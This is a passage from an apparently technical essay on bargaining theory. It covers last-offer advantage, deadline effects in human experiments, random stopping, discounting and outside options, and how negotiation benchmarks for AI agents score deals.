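The book and the ball are worth the same to A, but the book has value in more of B's possible lists. A should therefore give up the book and accept a small risk that B refuses. Adding a ball would make the offer acceptable under only one more list, and A would lose a point for certain. To remove the risk entirely, A would also have to give up a hat, which is worth too much to A.

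B would refuse only under the two lists in which the book is worth nothing. With these odds, two players who care only about points and reason perfectly would still end with zero in one game out of seven. A failed final offer therefore does not by itself show that either agent played badly.

B takes no such gamble if it makes the last offer. Under Lewis and colleagues' rules for drawing values, B knows that A must want hats. B can offer one hat, keep 10 points and be certain that A will gain by accepting. When values are hidden, A's expected score from making the last offer falls from 9 points to 7.7, but B's is unchanged.

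B's certainty comes entirely from those rules. Under *NegotiateBench*'s looser rules, hats would be worthless to A in four of 14 possible lists, and offering one hat would bring B an expected 7.1 points. Offering a ball as well would bring slightly more, 7.4. An apparently technical condition on the random draw therefore adds more than two and a half points to B's expected score when B makes the last offer.

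Hidden values also complicate reasoning back from turn 9 to turn 8. If A expects 7.7 from waiting, it should accept a certain 8. B could offer A that 8 by proposing to keep the book and one ball, which would give B 6 instead of the 4 it gets if A gives up only the book on turn 9. But the proposal may also lead A to conclude that B wants the book. A can then be sure that B will accept the book alone on turn 9, so waiting is worth 9 and A should turn down the 8. The value of waiting therefore depends on what A learns from B's offer as well as on how many turns remain.

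Game theorists handle this with *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which specifies each player's beliefs as well as its moves and requires the beliefs to follow from earlier play wherever possible. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) uses a version of the item game with hidden values but no conversation. The turn-9 table covers only the last part of such a calculation. A full solution would also need to include what each of the 14 possible Bs would have offered on earlier turns.

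### What the argument takes for granted

Backward induction assumes that players care only about points. Osborne and Rubinstein make this explicit, ruling out any concern for the offers and refusals that led to the deal. But a responder who feels insulted by an offer of one point out of ten may prefer zero, and people often refuse low offers. An AI agent might refuse them too if it learned from human negotiations or is instructed to insist on fairness.

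Both players also have to reason ahead to the end of the game, and each has to expect the other to do so. A's refusals on turns 2 to 8 make sense only if A foresees turn 9. B has a reason to give in early only if it also foresees turn 9 and believes A does.

Finally, both sides have to know the limit and keep track of it. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) describes two merging firms that must adopt one firm's software, and both get zero if they run out of time. If both have perfect recall, they agree immediately on the software of the firm that makes the offers. The paper then considers an absentminded responder. A responder that can't tell whether an offer is the last one has a reason to refuse it, since a better offer might follow. An AI agent that loses count of turns is in much the same position.

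Srivastava and Aqlan's results suggest that the final step of the argument holds up better against real opponents than the earlier steps do. In GLEE's price negotiations, their agent sometimes held out until the second-last round and then made a counteroffer close to the opponent's limit. Opponents accepted 216 of 246 such offers in the competition's final phase, roughly as the theory says a responder with no time left should, and the median deal gave the agent 99% of the gap between the two sides' limits.

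Following the theory hurt the agent, however, when it had to divide a sum of money. An early version opened by asking for less than half whenever the opponent would hold the last offer. Srivastava and Aqlan call this their largest design error, because most players settle near an even split and the agent was conceding to a threat that few of them would have carried out. When they later replayed logged games with different strategies, pure equilibrium play scored five to nine percentile points below the finished agent, even where the logs fixed every move the opponent made. Insisting on an even split did about as badly. GLEE scores a result by its rank among earlier results in the same role, so these losses are in rank, not money. They are still a reason not to assume that opponents reason backward from the last offer.

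Patience also had a weaker effect than theory predicts. Srivastava and Aqlan estimated the smallest share of the money that opponents would accept. For a typical AI opponent facing a player with a discount factor of 0.95, this minimum share rose from 28% when the opponent's own factor was 0.8 to about 51% when the opponent lost nothing by waiting. Rubinstein's formula gives 17% and 100% for the same two cases.

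### What a responder gains by being known to refuse

B could try to escape its weak position by announcing on turn 8 that it will refuse anything below 6 points. Binmore and colleagues explain that A should ignore this threat, because a threat is credible only if the player who makes it would want to carry it out. On turn 10, B would rather accept 4 points than refuse and get zero. If B could bind itself in advance, the threat would work, because A would have to choose between offering at least 6 points and getting no deal.

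A reputation for refusing low offers can have the same effect as a binding promise. Suppose A believes that every responder refuses anything worth less than 3 points. Offering only the book now succeeds for just 8 of the 14 lists, which gives A an expected 5.1 points. A's best offer becomes the book and two balls, which succeeds for 12 lists and leaves A with 7 points, or 6.0 on average. In the worked deal, B would then score 8 instead of 4. The 4-point offer was already above the threshold, but A doesn't know B's values and has to offer more to make acceptance likely.

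To earn that reputation, B might have to turn down one or two points in an earlier game, but it would gain four extra points later. Neither Softmax's league nor NegotiateBench lets a player carry a reputation from one game to the next, so a refusal there brings no later benefit. A program can be written to reject low offers, and NegotiateBench's example program rejects anything below half. But its opponent can't read the code, so the program loses deals without leading the opponent to offer more.

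### Pressure on both players and advantage to one

The forced-zero ending pressures both players to settle, because both get nothing if the turns run out. It also gives an advantage to the player who makes the last effective offer. These two effects are easy to confuse, but changing the limit from ten turns to nine gives the advantage to the other player without removing the pressure to settle.

*Application*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on negotiation, describes a lawsuit in which a plaintiff and a defendant alternate settlement offers until the court date, and both know what the judge will award. If the award is $100,000 and going to court costs each side $20,000, a defendant who makes the last offer can offer $80,000, which is all the plaintiff would clear in court. A plaintiff who makes the last offer can demand $120,000, which is what the defendant would lose in court.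 Whoever goes last captures the $40,000 that the two sides save by settling. If court were free, going last would bring no advantage, and neither side would be under any pressure to settle. The item game is an extreme case, because failing to agree destroys the whole value of the pool.

A deadline can put pressure on both players without giving either an advantage at the start. MIT OpenCourseWare also describes a game with a deadline in which a coin toss decides who makes each offer, and both players get zero if they never agree. If only one toss remains, the winner takes everything, so before the toss each player expects half on average. If two tosses remain and waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, the winner of the first has to offer half, because the other player could refuse and expect half from the second toss.

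Agents may respond to one effect and not the other. If two agents always reach a deal on turn 10 and always split the points evenly, they are responding to the pressure to agree, but the first player isn't using its advantage. A high agreement rate near the limit is therefore weak evidence that agents understand who holds the last offer. Similarly, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* lists a small first-proposer advantage for Game Arena's bargaining, but this could be because the models don't exploit the last offer, not because the last offer gives little power.

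A more direct test would have the same agents play the same deal with nine turns and with ten. In the worked deal, backward induction predicts that with ten turns A scores 9 and B scores 4 if A gives up the book, and that with nine turns A scores 3 or 6 and B scores 10. If the scores hardly change, the agents are not using the last offer, even if they readily settle before time runs out.

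## Why agreements come late: hidden values and human experiments

If A and B could see each other's values and reason back from turn 9, they wouldn't need all ten turns. On turn 2, B could offer the split that A would insist on anyway, and A could accept it on turn 3. People, however, tend to hold out until little time remains, partly because each is trying to learn what the other will settle for without revealing what they would settle for themselves.

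### What an early offer gives away

Suppose A opens by offering B the book and two balls, the efficient split that gives A 7 points and B 8. The offer mainly shows B that A would settle for two hats and a ball, which gives B a starting point for asking for more. B loses nothing by refusing, since a deal is worth as much on turn 10 as on turn 2. It can ask for the last ball as well and return to A's terms later if A won't move.

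A can avoid this by opening with a demand for nearly everything, and B can do the same. They make no progress, but neither has revealed its values.

A can also learn about B's values from a refusal. Before the first offer, A thinks B could have any of 14 lists of values. Suppose A believes that B accepts any offer worth at least five points and refuses anything less. If B refuses the book and two balls, A can rule out nine of the lists. In all five that remain, a hat is worth at least two points to B. A would conclude that it had offered the wrong items and might offer a hat next.

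That conclusion would be wrong in the worked deal, because hats are worth nothing to B. B turned down eight points in the hope of ten, and A may now offer the book and a hat, which are worth only four points to B. When there are several types of item, a player who refuses a good offer misleads the other player about which items it wants. Refusing as a bluff is safer in a negotiation over price, where the other side can respond only by changing the amount.

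### Two models of rational waiting

Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analyse a case in which early offers reveal so much that nobody should make one. Two automated agents divide a fixed amount. Each has a firm deadline that the other doesn't know, and either can make or accept an offer at any moment. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier of the two deadlines, when the agent with that deadline gives the other the whole amount.

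Suppose A and B are dividing $100. A must finish by noon and B by three, but neither knows the other's deadline. If A offers B $60 at eleven, the offer suggests that A is short of time, because an agent with a late deadline would expect to outlast its opponent and take the whole amount. B should therefore refuse. If B accepted, that would suggest to A that B was short of time too, and that A could have got more by waiting. So neither makes a serious offer before noon, when A gives up the full $100. Sandholm and Vulkan find that in most cases an agent's patience and attitude to risk don't affect what it gets.

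In the item game, both players know they share the same turn limit, so neither can outlast the other and the all-or-nothing result doesn't apply. But they don't know each other's values, so a player still has reason to ask why its opponent is being generous so early.

In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information*, Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2013) study a setting closer to the item game, with a hidden value and a known deadline. A seller makes all the offers, and only the buyer knows how much they value the item. Delay makes a deal less valuable to both parties.

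Suppose, in a simplified version with two offers, that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the seller has no use for the item, and waiting for the second offer reduces each side's gain by 10%. If the buyer refuses the first price, the seller infers that the buyer's value is probably not very high and lowers the price. The seller does best by asking for about $47 and then about $42. A buyer who values the item above about $85 accepts the first price, because losing 10% of a large gain is worse than paying a few dollars more. About 15% of buyers accept the first price, about 42% accept the second, and about 42% never buy.

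Fuchs and Skrzypacz find a similar pattern when the seller can revise the price very often. Some deals happen gradually as the price falls, many happen at the deadline, and some pairs never agree even though both would have gained. Making disagreement worse for both sides leads to more deals, and a larger share of them happen at the deadline.

Forcing payoffs to zero when there is no deal makes disagreement about as bad as it can be, so this model suggests that deals should come closer to the turn limit. Most item games also lack the cost of delay that leads some buyers to settle early. The percentages don't apply to the item game, though, because both of its players have hidden values, both make offers, and they trade several things at once.

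Rational players can also fail to agree when only one of them knows how much there is to divide. If claiming that the amount was small always led to a deal on those terms, the informed player would make that claim even when the amount was large. *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (2018) analyses this case with a deadline and finds that no equilibrium is both equal and efficient for every possible amount.

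### How people behave as time runs out

In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) studied when people reached agreement in a range of laboratory experiments. Deals were heavily concentrated in the final seconds, a pattern now known as the *deadline effect*. Crawford (2001), in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, describes related experiments that Roth ran with other colleagues. Pairs could exchange almost any message for ten or twelve minutes, and any feasible deal they reached in that time was binding.

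In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) report that changes in the bargaining conditions affected the timing of agreements much less than their terms. They also cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

People may need all the time they have to reach a deal, so late deals don't prove that anyone is waiting on purpose. To test this, Gneezy and colleagues designed a game in which a deadline should completely change who has the power. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, each worth five cents. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either offer at least one more token or end the game, leaving both with nothing.

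Without a deadline, backward induction gives the responder 24 tokens. A proposer who cares only about money would always rather raise the offer than end the game, so the responder can keep refusing until the offer leaves the proposer only one token. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the final seconds, when the responder has no time to hold out for more, and offer a single token.

Ninety-six people played 25 games each, with changing partners.

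| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the responder, in theory | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens for the responder, average deal | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Games without a deal | 13% | 20% | 22% |

With the one-minute limit, 87.5% of deals came in the last 10 seconds, and with the three-minute limit, 76% came in the last 20 seconds. People didn't need that long to agree. Without a deadline, 42% of deals came within the first 40 seconds, compared with 15% under the three-minute limit. Proposers caused most of the delay by holding back their last offers, which responders generally accepted within a few seconds.

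The proposers gained from waiting, but the deadline moved only two or three tokens from the responder to the proposer, while backward induction predicts 23. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that the theory predicts the direction of the effect correctly but not its size. It seems sensible to start by expecting the same of the turn limit in the item game, where the predicted swings are also large.

But their proposers made every offer, whereas players in the item game take turns. *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining* found that people settled earlier when they alternated as proposer and when the amount shrank over time. Agreements may therefore bunch less towards the end of the item game, and less still in versions where late deals are worth less.

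### Time pressure and the quality of deals

In *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) found that higher time pressure led people to concede more, cooperate more and reach more agreements. Time pressure affected negotiators' strategy more when the deadline was near and the negotiation was simple, and less when the opponent was inflexible.

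This need not conflict with Gneezy and colleagues' finding that deadlines led to more failures, because a tight deadline can make people keener to agree and still leave some of them without a deal. Their game without a deadline could end only when someone made a choice, whereas the games with one-minute and three-minute limits could also end because time ran out. Under the one-minute limit, proposers rarely walked away, but time ran out far more often than under the three-minute limit.

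The effect also depends on whom a negotiator acts for. In *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but the experiment did not find the same effect when they had to answer to a group they represented. A representative may worry about looking weak, and a deadline makes that worry worse.

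Hurried agreements can also be worse. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) links time pressure to greater use of rules of thumb and fewer win-win deals. In the worked deal, A and B could save time by taking three items each, but both would score more if they first learned something about each other's values. They are less likely to do this in the last two turns. Agents could therefore agree often and still miss out on a lot of points.

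### Why people refuse low offers, or never make them

Backward induction predicts that the last proposer will offer very little and that the responder will accept it. In practice, people often offer more and reject small offers. They may dislike unequal splits enough to give up money to avoid them. They may not look far enough ahead to see how strong or weak their position is. Or they may understand the game but expect the other player to refuse a low offer. Any of these could lead a proposer to offer close to half, so experimenters have tried to remove them one at a time.

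In the ultimatum game, looking ahead is trivial and no better offer can follow. Someone who refuses a dollar is therefore choosing to get nothing, which is good evidence that they care about something besides money, such as fairness or revenge.

The proposer's behavior is harder to interpret, because a generous offer could come from fairness or from fear of refusal. In *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) compared the ultimatum game with a version in which the recipient could not refuse. Proposers gave considerably less in that version, though many still gave something. Fear of refusal therefore explains only part of the generosity in ultimatum games.

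Proposers can be just as stubborn as responders. In Gneezy and colleagues' game without a deadline, responders refused an offer of 13 tokens 128 times. Each time, the proposer could have offered 14 and still kept 11. In 25 cases the proposer ended the game and took nothing. A selfish player had no reason to stop, however pessimistic they were about the reply, because another offer could not have left them with less.

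People's idea of an acceptable split also changes with the situation. When Gneezy and colleagues added a second responder, whom the proposer could turn to if the first refused, the average accepted offer under a three-minute limit fell from 11.5 tokens to 8.5. Backward induction predicts no change, because a selfish responder facing a deadline should accept one token even without a competitor. Zwick and Mak conclude from experiments with alternating offers that the same person can be self-interested at some times and concerned with equality at others. A player's refusal of a low offer should therefore not be treated as a fixed trait.

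### Testing how far people look ahead

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, used a three-round bargaining game between two people. The first person proposed how to divide about $5. If the second person refused, the second person proposed how to divide about $2.50. If the first person refused that offer, the first person made a final one, with about $1.25 left. A third refusal left both with nothing.

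As in Ståhl's three-offer game, the first player should open by offering only $1.25, the amount the second player could get by refusing, and keep the other $3.75.

People offered far more than this. To find out why, Johnson and colleagues had some of them play against a computer program, after telling them that it would follow the equilibrium strategy. Nobody needs to be fair to a program, and this one would not refuse out of spite. They then taught the players backward induction. The average offers, which Johnson and colleagues reported in a 1998 working version, were as follows:

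| Proposer and opponent | Average opening offer |
|---|---|
| Untrained person facing another person | $2.11 |
| Untrained person facing the program | $1.84 |
| Trained person facing the program | $1.22 |

Replacing the human opponent with a program closed 27 cents of the 86-cent gap between $2.11 and the equilibrium offer of about $1.25, and teaching the players closed the rest. If they had already understood the game and been generous only out of fairness or fear of refusal, they should have offered the program about $1.25 from the start.

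Johnson and colleagues also recorded what people looked at before deciding. The screen hid the amount available in each round until the player chose to look at it. Anyone reasoning backward should look at the last round first, then compare it with the second, and the second with the first. Trained players roughly followed this pattern, but untrained players mostly didn't, and those whose searches were furthest from it also made decisions furthest from equilibrium. About 10% never looked at the last amount, according to Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*. Some people treated the first round as if it were the whole game, and others looked just one round ahead.

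It is less clear how much of the gap is due to limited look-ahead. The 1998 version attributes most of it to limited computation and some to fairness, while Crawford's later summary divides it about equally between limited thinking and a desire for revenge. These estimates may differ partly because the answer depends on which cause the experimenter removes first. When trained people bargained with untrained people, offers were around $1.68, about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. Understanding the game lowered offers only about half as much when the opponent was a person who might refuse.

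Players had no reason to be fair to the program or to fear that it would reject an equilibrium offer. Because the program removed both motives at once, the experiment separates limited look-ahead from fairness and fear of rejection, but it can't separate those two from each other.

Results from games over a few dollars are open to the objection that the stakes are low. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*, where contestants compete for valuable prizes. They take turns spinning a wheel, and the highest total that doesn't go over a limit wins, so an early contestant has to think about everyone still to come. Contestants have no reason to share, yet many play as if only the next contestant mattered.

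In another experiment, described in Crawford's 2001 survey, Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues compared a one-stage bargaining game with the second stage of a two-stage game, where the remaining choices and payoffs were equivalent. Proposers were less aggressive when they reached the position after an earlier stage, whereas backward induction assumes that this history makes no difference. A player's behavior in a stand-alone ultimatum game may therefore be a poor guide to what the same player will do at the last effective offer, on turn 9 of a ten-turn game, after eight turns of offers and refusals.

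### What this predicts for other agents

An agent that bargains as people do should reach many of its deals in the last few turns. The timing of deals is informative only if the researcher also changes the turn limit, as Gneezy and colleagues did. Agents that settle around turn 5 whether they have ten turns or thirty probably just need about five turns to find a deal. If they settle on turn 9 or 10 of a ten-turn game and on turn 29 or 30 of a thirty-turn game, they are responding to the limit.

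Concessions should also grow as the limit approaches, though less against an opponent that refuses to concede. It's better to measure concessions in the agent's own points than in items. A loses three points by giving up the book and two balls, the same as by giving up one hat, so counting items would make the first concession look three times as large.

Some games should end without a deal, because even perfect reasoners can fail to agree when the last proposer has to guess what the responder wants. Gneezy and colleagues' failure rates of around 20% are only a rough guide for the item game, because some of their players ran out of time, which can't happen if only turns are limited. An agent that always reaches a deal may be very good at reading its opponents, or it may be giving away more than it needs to. Its average score in completed deals would help distinguish the two.

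An agent's refusal is easiest to interpret on the final turn. No turns follow turn 10, so if B knows which turn it is and still rejects four points, neither limited look-ahead nor hope of a better offer from A can explain it. A generous offer from A on turn 9 is much harder to interpret, because A might value fairness, might expect B to refuse anything less, or might not have noticed that B has only one turn left.

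## Other endings: random stopping, discounting and outside options

Holding out until turn 9 works because A knows that turn 10 is the last and loses nothing by waiting for it. A designer can remove the first condition by hiding the limit, or the second by making late deals worth less. A designer can also give players something if they fail to agree. All three changes weaken the last effective offer, but they also change what we can infer about the players from a failed game.

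### Drawing the limit at random

Cao and colleagues first tried a fixed limit of ten turns and found that it favored the first player, who could wait until turn 9 and then make a lopsided offer that the other player had to accept. To remove this advantage, they drew a new limit of between 4 and 10 turns for each game from a truncated Poisson distribution with a mean of 7. If 7 is the mean before truncation, the limit is 6 or 7 in about 36% of games and 10 in about 9%.

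If the turn limit is even, which happens in 54% of draws, the first player (A) makes the last offer that the other player (B) can accept. Suppose the players know the odds but not the limit, and can divide the pie in any proportion. On turn 9, A can demand the whole pie, but B gets a turn to accept only if the limit is 10. Once a game has reached turn 9, the chance of that is 41%, so A's offer is worth 41% of the pie. On turn 8, B must therefore leave A 41%. B keeps 59%, but A gets a turn to accept only 57% of the time, so B's offer is worth 34% of the pie. Repeating this calculation back to turn 1 gives A's first offer a value of 54% of the pie, the same as the chance that the limit is even. With a fixed limit of ten turns, A would get the whole pie.

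In theory, the random limit therefore removes nearly all of the first player's advantage. It's less clear how much the agents could respond to it. Cao and colleagues' networks received the pool, their own values and the other player's latest message and proposal, but no turn number, so they could only estimate from the offers how close the end was.

Short games also leave less time to exchange information. Cao and colleagues trained some agents to maximize the two players' combined score, which requires finding out who values what. Without communication, these agents achieved 95% of the best possible combined score. Agents that could see each other's proposals achieved 93% under the random limit, but they beat the silent agents when they had all ten turns. Cao and colleagues suggest that the agents that saw proposals were slowly learning to use them as a code for their values.

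### A constant chance of stopping

*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared language models on eight games, including a version of this one in which the pool was worth 30 points to each player. There was no risk of a random ending in the first eight rounds. After that, the game had a 20% chance of ending in each round, and both players scored zero if it did. Each round was one player's move, and the rules didn't limit the number of rounds, so no turn was certain to be the last.

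A chance of stopping has the same effect on expected scores as a discount factor. Let ε be the chance that the game stops before the next turn. A player who expects *x* points on that turn gets them with probability 1 − ε and otherwise gets zero, so waiting is worth (1 − ε)*x*. This equals δ*x* with δ = 1 − ε, so Ståhl's and Rubinstein's formulas still apply.

Random stopping greatly reduces the importance of the last offer but doesn't eliminate it. If a 20% chance of stopping applied throughout a ten-turn game, nine offers would count, and the first player's share would be (1 + 0.8⁹) / 1.8, or about 63%. With an eleventh turn, ten offers would count and the share would be about 50%. Without the chance of stopping, adding that turn would cut the first player's share from 100% to zero.

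GAMEBoT's rule weakens it further. Once stopping is possible, a player who refuses an offer and makes a counteroffer can expect 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%, of a divisible pie. The player who makes the last offer guaranteed a reply must therefore leave the other player 44% and keeps 56%. But players lose nothing by waiting during the safe rounds, so they can still stall until about round 8.

One sample game shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is responding to the rule. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, accepted an offer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet just as the risk of stopping began, and gave that risk as one of its reasons. But the prompt had already advised models to consider being more cooperative in later rounds. GPT-4o mini also valued the offer at 23 points when the items were worth 14 to it, and might have refused if it had added correctly.

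Random stopping and discounting have the same effect on expected scores, but not on individual games. A discount reduces the value of every late deal, while random stopping leaves some deals at full value and prevents others. With a 20% chance of stopping after every turn, two agents that always need ten turns to agree would reach a deal in only 13% of games. Their low agreement rate would partly reflect bad luck, and a researcher would need more games to compare them with other agents.

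### Making late deals worth less

Li and Wellman combine the turn limit, random stopping and discounting in a family of games called Barg(*T*, ε, γ), where *T* is the turn limit, ε is the chance that the game stops on each turn, and γ is the discount factor. A player who agrees on turn *t* to a share worth *s* points scores γ^*t* × *s*, and both players score zero if there is no deal.

They compared two settings. Barg(10, 0, 1) is the ordinary ten-turn game, with no random stopping and no discounting, which they describe as similar to an ultimatum game. Barg(30, 0.125, 0.935) has a limit of 30 turns, a 12.5% chance of stopping on each turn and a 6.5% loss of value per turn. Together, stopping and discounting give an effective discount factor of 0.875 × 0.935, or about 0.82, so each turn of delay reduces a deal's expected value by about 18%.

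The limit of 30 turns has little influence. If neither player ever accepted, the game would last about eight turns on average, and only 2% of games would reach turn 30. The first player gets about 55% by Ståhl's formula, whether 29 or 30 offers count.

The 6.5% discount on its own would have much less effect in a short game. With nine offers that count, the first player would get 80% of a divisible pie, and with ten offers, 25%. To bring that gap below ten percentage points, the discount would have to be about 23% per turn.

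Indivisible items make mild discounting weaker still. In the worked deal, a book, a hat and a ball are worth 1, 3 and 1 to A, and 4, 0 and 2 to B. If the players can see each other's values, backward induction gives these scores:

| Expected loss per turn of delay | Ten-turn game | Nine-turn game |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 9, B 2 or 4 | A 3 or 6, B 10 |
| 6.5% | A 9, B 4 | A 6, B 10 |
| 18% | A 6, B 10 | A 6, B 10 |

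At a 6.5% discount, A's 9 points on the next turn are worth 8.4 now, so A still refuses 8. The discount gives the players a reason to settle at once, but A keeps the full advantage of the last offer. At 18%, the same 9 points are worth 7.4, so B can get A to settle for 8 on turn 8. By the same reasoning, A will accept 7 on turn 6 and 6 on turn 4. B then scores 10 whichever player makes the last offer, because of the values the two players drew.

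Steep discounting can also make it rational to accept a wasteful deal. Suppose B offers A the book, one hat and one ball, which would give A 5 points and B 4. After two more turns, they might agree on the split that gives A 7 and B 8. If points lose 18% of their value per turn, A's 7 points would be worth only 4.7 by then, so A should accept the worse split now. If points lose 6.5% per turn, A's 7 would be worth 6.1, so A should keep bargaining.

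Two of the simple strategies in Li and Wellman's comparison show how much the ending can matter. One, called Tough, never accepts an offer and always demands as much as possible. The other, called Soft, accepts every offer. These were their average scores against all 17 kinds of agent, weighted equally:

| Strategy | Barg(10, 0, 1) | Barg(30, 0.125, 0.935) |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Soft | 3.8 | 4.4 |

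Tough did slightly better in the ordinary game and much worse when delay was penalised. Soft's average rose even though late deals were worth less, perhaps because opponents opened with better offers to reach a deal quickly. But Li and Wellman changed the turn limit, the stopping chance and the discount together, so the results can't show which change caused these differences.

### Something to fall back on

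Outside options also weaken the last offer. If B can get 7 points elsewhere, B can credibly refuse the 4 points that A would otherwise offer on turn 9, and A has to offer the book and two balls, worth 8 to B.

If A also has an outside option, worth 5, only two efficient splits leave both players better off than walking away: A gets 7 and B gets 8, or A gets 6 and B gets 10. A proposes the first split if A makes the last offer, and B proposes the second if B makes it. Making the last offer instead of B therefore gains A one point, compared with at least three when the players get zero for failing to agree.

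In Konicki and colleagues' version, each player's outside option is a private bundle of items such as books, hats and balls, which the player values in the same way as items from the pool. Either player can end the negotiation and take this bundle, and both receive their bundles if the rounds run out. A deal in round *r* is worth γ^(*r*−1) times the player's share, while a failure in round *r* pays γ^*r* times the bundle's value. Failure is therefore discounted by one more round than a deal in the same round, which gives players a small reason to accept an offer that only matches their outside option.

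Discounting in this game also favors player 1, who opens every round. Player 2 can accept player 1's offer in the same round, but player 1 can't accept a counteroffer until the next round, when it is worth less.

Walking away can now be the right choice. If A and B each have an outside option worth 8, no split of the pool gives both of them at least 8 points, so they should not agree. An agent that always reaches a deal would make a mistake here. A researcher can find these cases by checking all 24 splits against the two outside options.

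Other failures are harder to judge. Suppose A can see B's values and has an outside option worth 6, but knows only that B's outside option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 7. On the last effective offer, A can give B 8 points, which B will accept, and keep 7. Or A can offer B only the book, worth 4, and keep 9 if B accepts. The greedier offer succeeds half the time and gives A an average of 7.5 points, so A should make it. When B refuses, A gets 6 and B gets 7, although the safer offer would have given them 7 and 8. If A got nothing without a deal, the greedier offer would average only 4.5 points, and A should make the safer one. Outside options can therefore cause negotiations to fail even when a deal would leave both players better off.

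Outside options also reduce the expected loss from random stopping. With a 20% chance of stopping, a player who expects 7 points on the next turn loses an average of 1.4 points by waiting if failure gives zero, but only 0.2 if failure gives 6. The chance of stopping no longer works like a simple discount factor, and a player with a good outside option has less to lose by waiting longer.

### Revealing an outside option

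B would benefit if A knew that B's outside option was worth 7. B could say this in a chat message, but it would have the same reason to claim 7 if the true value were 2, so A would have little reason to believe the message. The truthful signal in Konicki and colleagues' game solves this problem by showing whether B's outside option is above or below a fixed threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 5. B should reveal a high outside option, because A will then offer B 8 points instead of making the greedy offer. If A expects this, it can take B's continued silence as a sign that B's outside option is low, so hiding a low value gains B little. But if A knew only that B's outside option was above 5, it couldn't be sure that 8 points would be enough.

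Revealing signals also changes what the game tests. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* built simplified models of this game in which the signals were the only hidden information, so nothing was hidden once both players had revealed them. A method that tracked players' beliefs had no clear advantage over one that didn't, perhaps because the models contained so little uncertainty. A researcher who wants to test how agents reason about hidden outside options may therefore prefer to leave the signal out.

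The table compares the endings for players who care only about points. In every version where players score zero if they fail to agree, a failed game means that both missed a better result, but not always that either played badly.

| Ending | Who gains power | Does delay cost anything? | Is a failed deal always a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, zero for no deal | Whoever makes the last effective offer | Not until the last effective offer has passed | No; a sensible final offer can fail when values are hidden |
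| Random limit of 4 to 10 turns | Neither player by much | Yes, once the game can stop | No; the game may stop before a reply |
| 20% chance of stopping after round 8 | Slightly, whoever makes the last offer sure of a reply | Only once stopping is possible | No; the game may stop before a reply |
| Fixed limit with discounting | The last proposer if the discount is mild and the game short; otherwise the limit matters little | Yes, throughout | No; hidden values can still defeat a sensible offer |
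| Private outside options | The player with the better outside option | Only with discounting or random stopping | No; sometimes no deal beats both outside options |
| Outside options with a truthful signal | A player who can reveal a high outside option | Only with discounting or random stopping | No; sometimes no deal beats both outside options |

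## How performance is scored and what the rankings measure

Researchers score bargaining agents in several ways, and an agent that leads one ranking can come last in another. The measures differ most in how they treat a game that ends without a deal, which can count as a large waste of points, a perfectly fair outcome, or a draw.

### Measures of a single deal

The simplest measure is a player's *own points*. In the worked deal, a book, a hat and a ball are worth 1, 3 and 1 to A, and 4, 0 and 2 to B. If A takes both hats and a ball, A scores 7 and B scores 8.

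*Total points* are the sum of the two scores, here 15. The highest possible total is 16, which the players reach if A takes the hats and B takes everything else. Some efficient deals total less, such as the 9–4 deal, with 13.

To measure only waste, a researcher can find the highest total among the splits that leave neither player worse off than the actual deal, then subtract the actual total. The difference measures how far the deal is from an efficient one, and it is zero for every efficient deal.

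*Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of the two scores. For the 7–8 deal it is √(7 × 8), or about 7.5. It is higher when the scores are larger or more balanced, and it is zero if either player scores zero.

*Envy-freeness up to one item* is a test of fairness. A player envies the other if it would rather have the other's items. The pool is worth ten points to each player, so this happens whenever a player scores less than five. The test allows envy if removing a single item from the other player's share would end it. Suppose A scores 9 whether it leaves B only the book or only one ball. If B gets the book, it has 4 points and values A's items at 6. Removing one ball from A's share would lower that to 4, so the deal passes. If B gets the ball, it has 2 points and values A's items at 8. Removing the book would lower that only to 4, so the deal fails.

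| A takes | Scores (A–B) | Total points | Points wasted | Nash welfare | Envy-free up to one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hats | 6–10 | 16 | 0 | 7.7 | Yes |
| 2 hats, 1 ball | 7–8 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 2 hats, 2 balls | 8–6 | 14 | 0 | 6.9 | Yes |
| 2 hats, 3 balls | 9–4 | 13 | 0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Everything but 1 ball | 9–2 | 11 | 2 | 4.2 | No |
| Book, 1 hat, 1 ball | 5–4 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 | Yes |
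| No deal | 0–0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | Yes |

The fairness test is easy to pass. Eleven of the 24 splits pass, and only four of those are efficient. A game that ends without a deal also passes, because neither player has anything for the other to envy. Researchers should therefore apply this measure only to completed deals and report failures separately.

Averages of Nash welfare need similar care, because the result depends on whether welfare is calculated for each game or from the players' average scores. If one game ends 10–0 and the next ends 0–10, each game has a Nash welfare of zero, but each player averages 5 points, and the geometric mean of those averages is 5. Both calculations are defensible. The first measures whether each deal was balanced, and the second measures whether the players did equally well over time.

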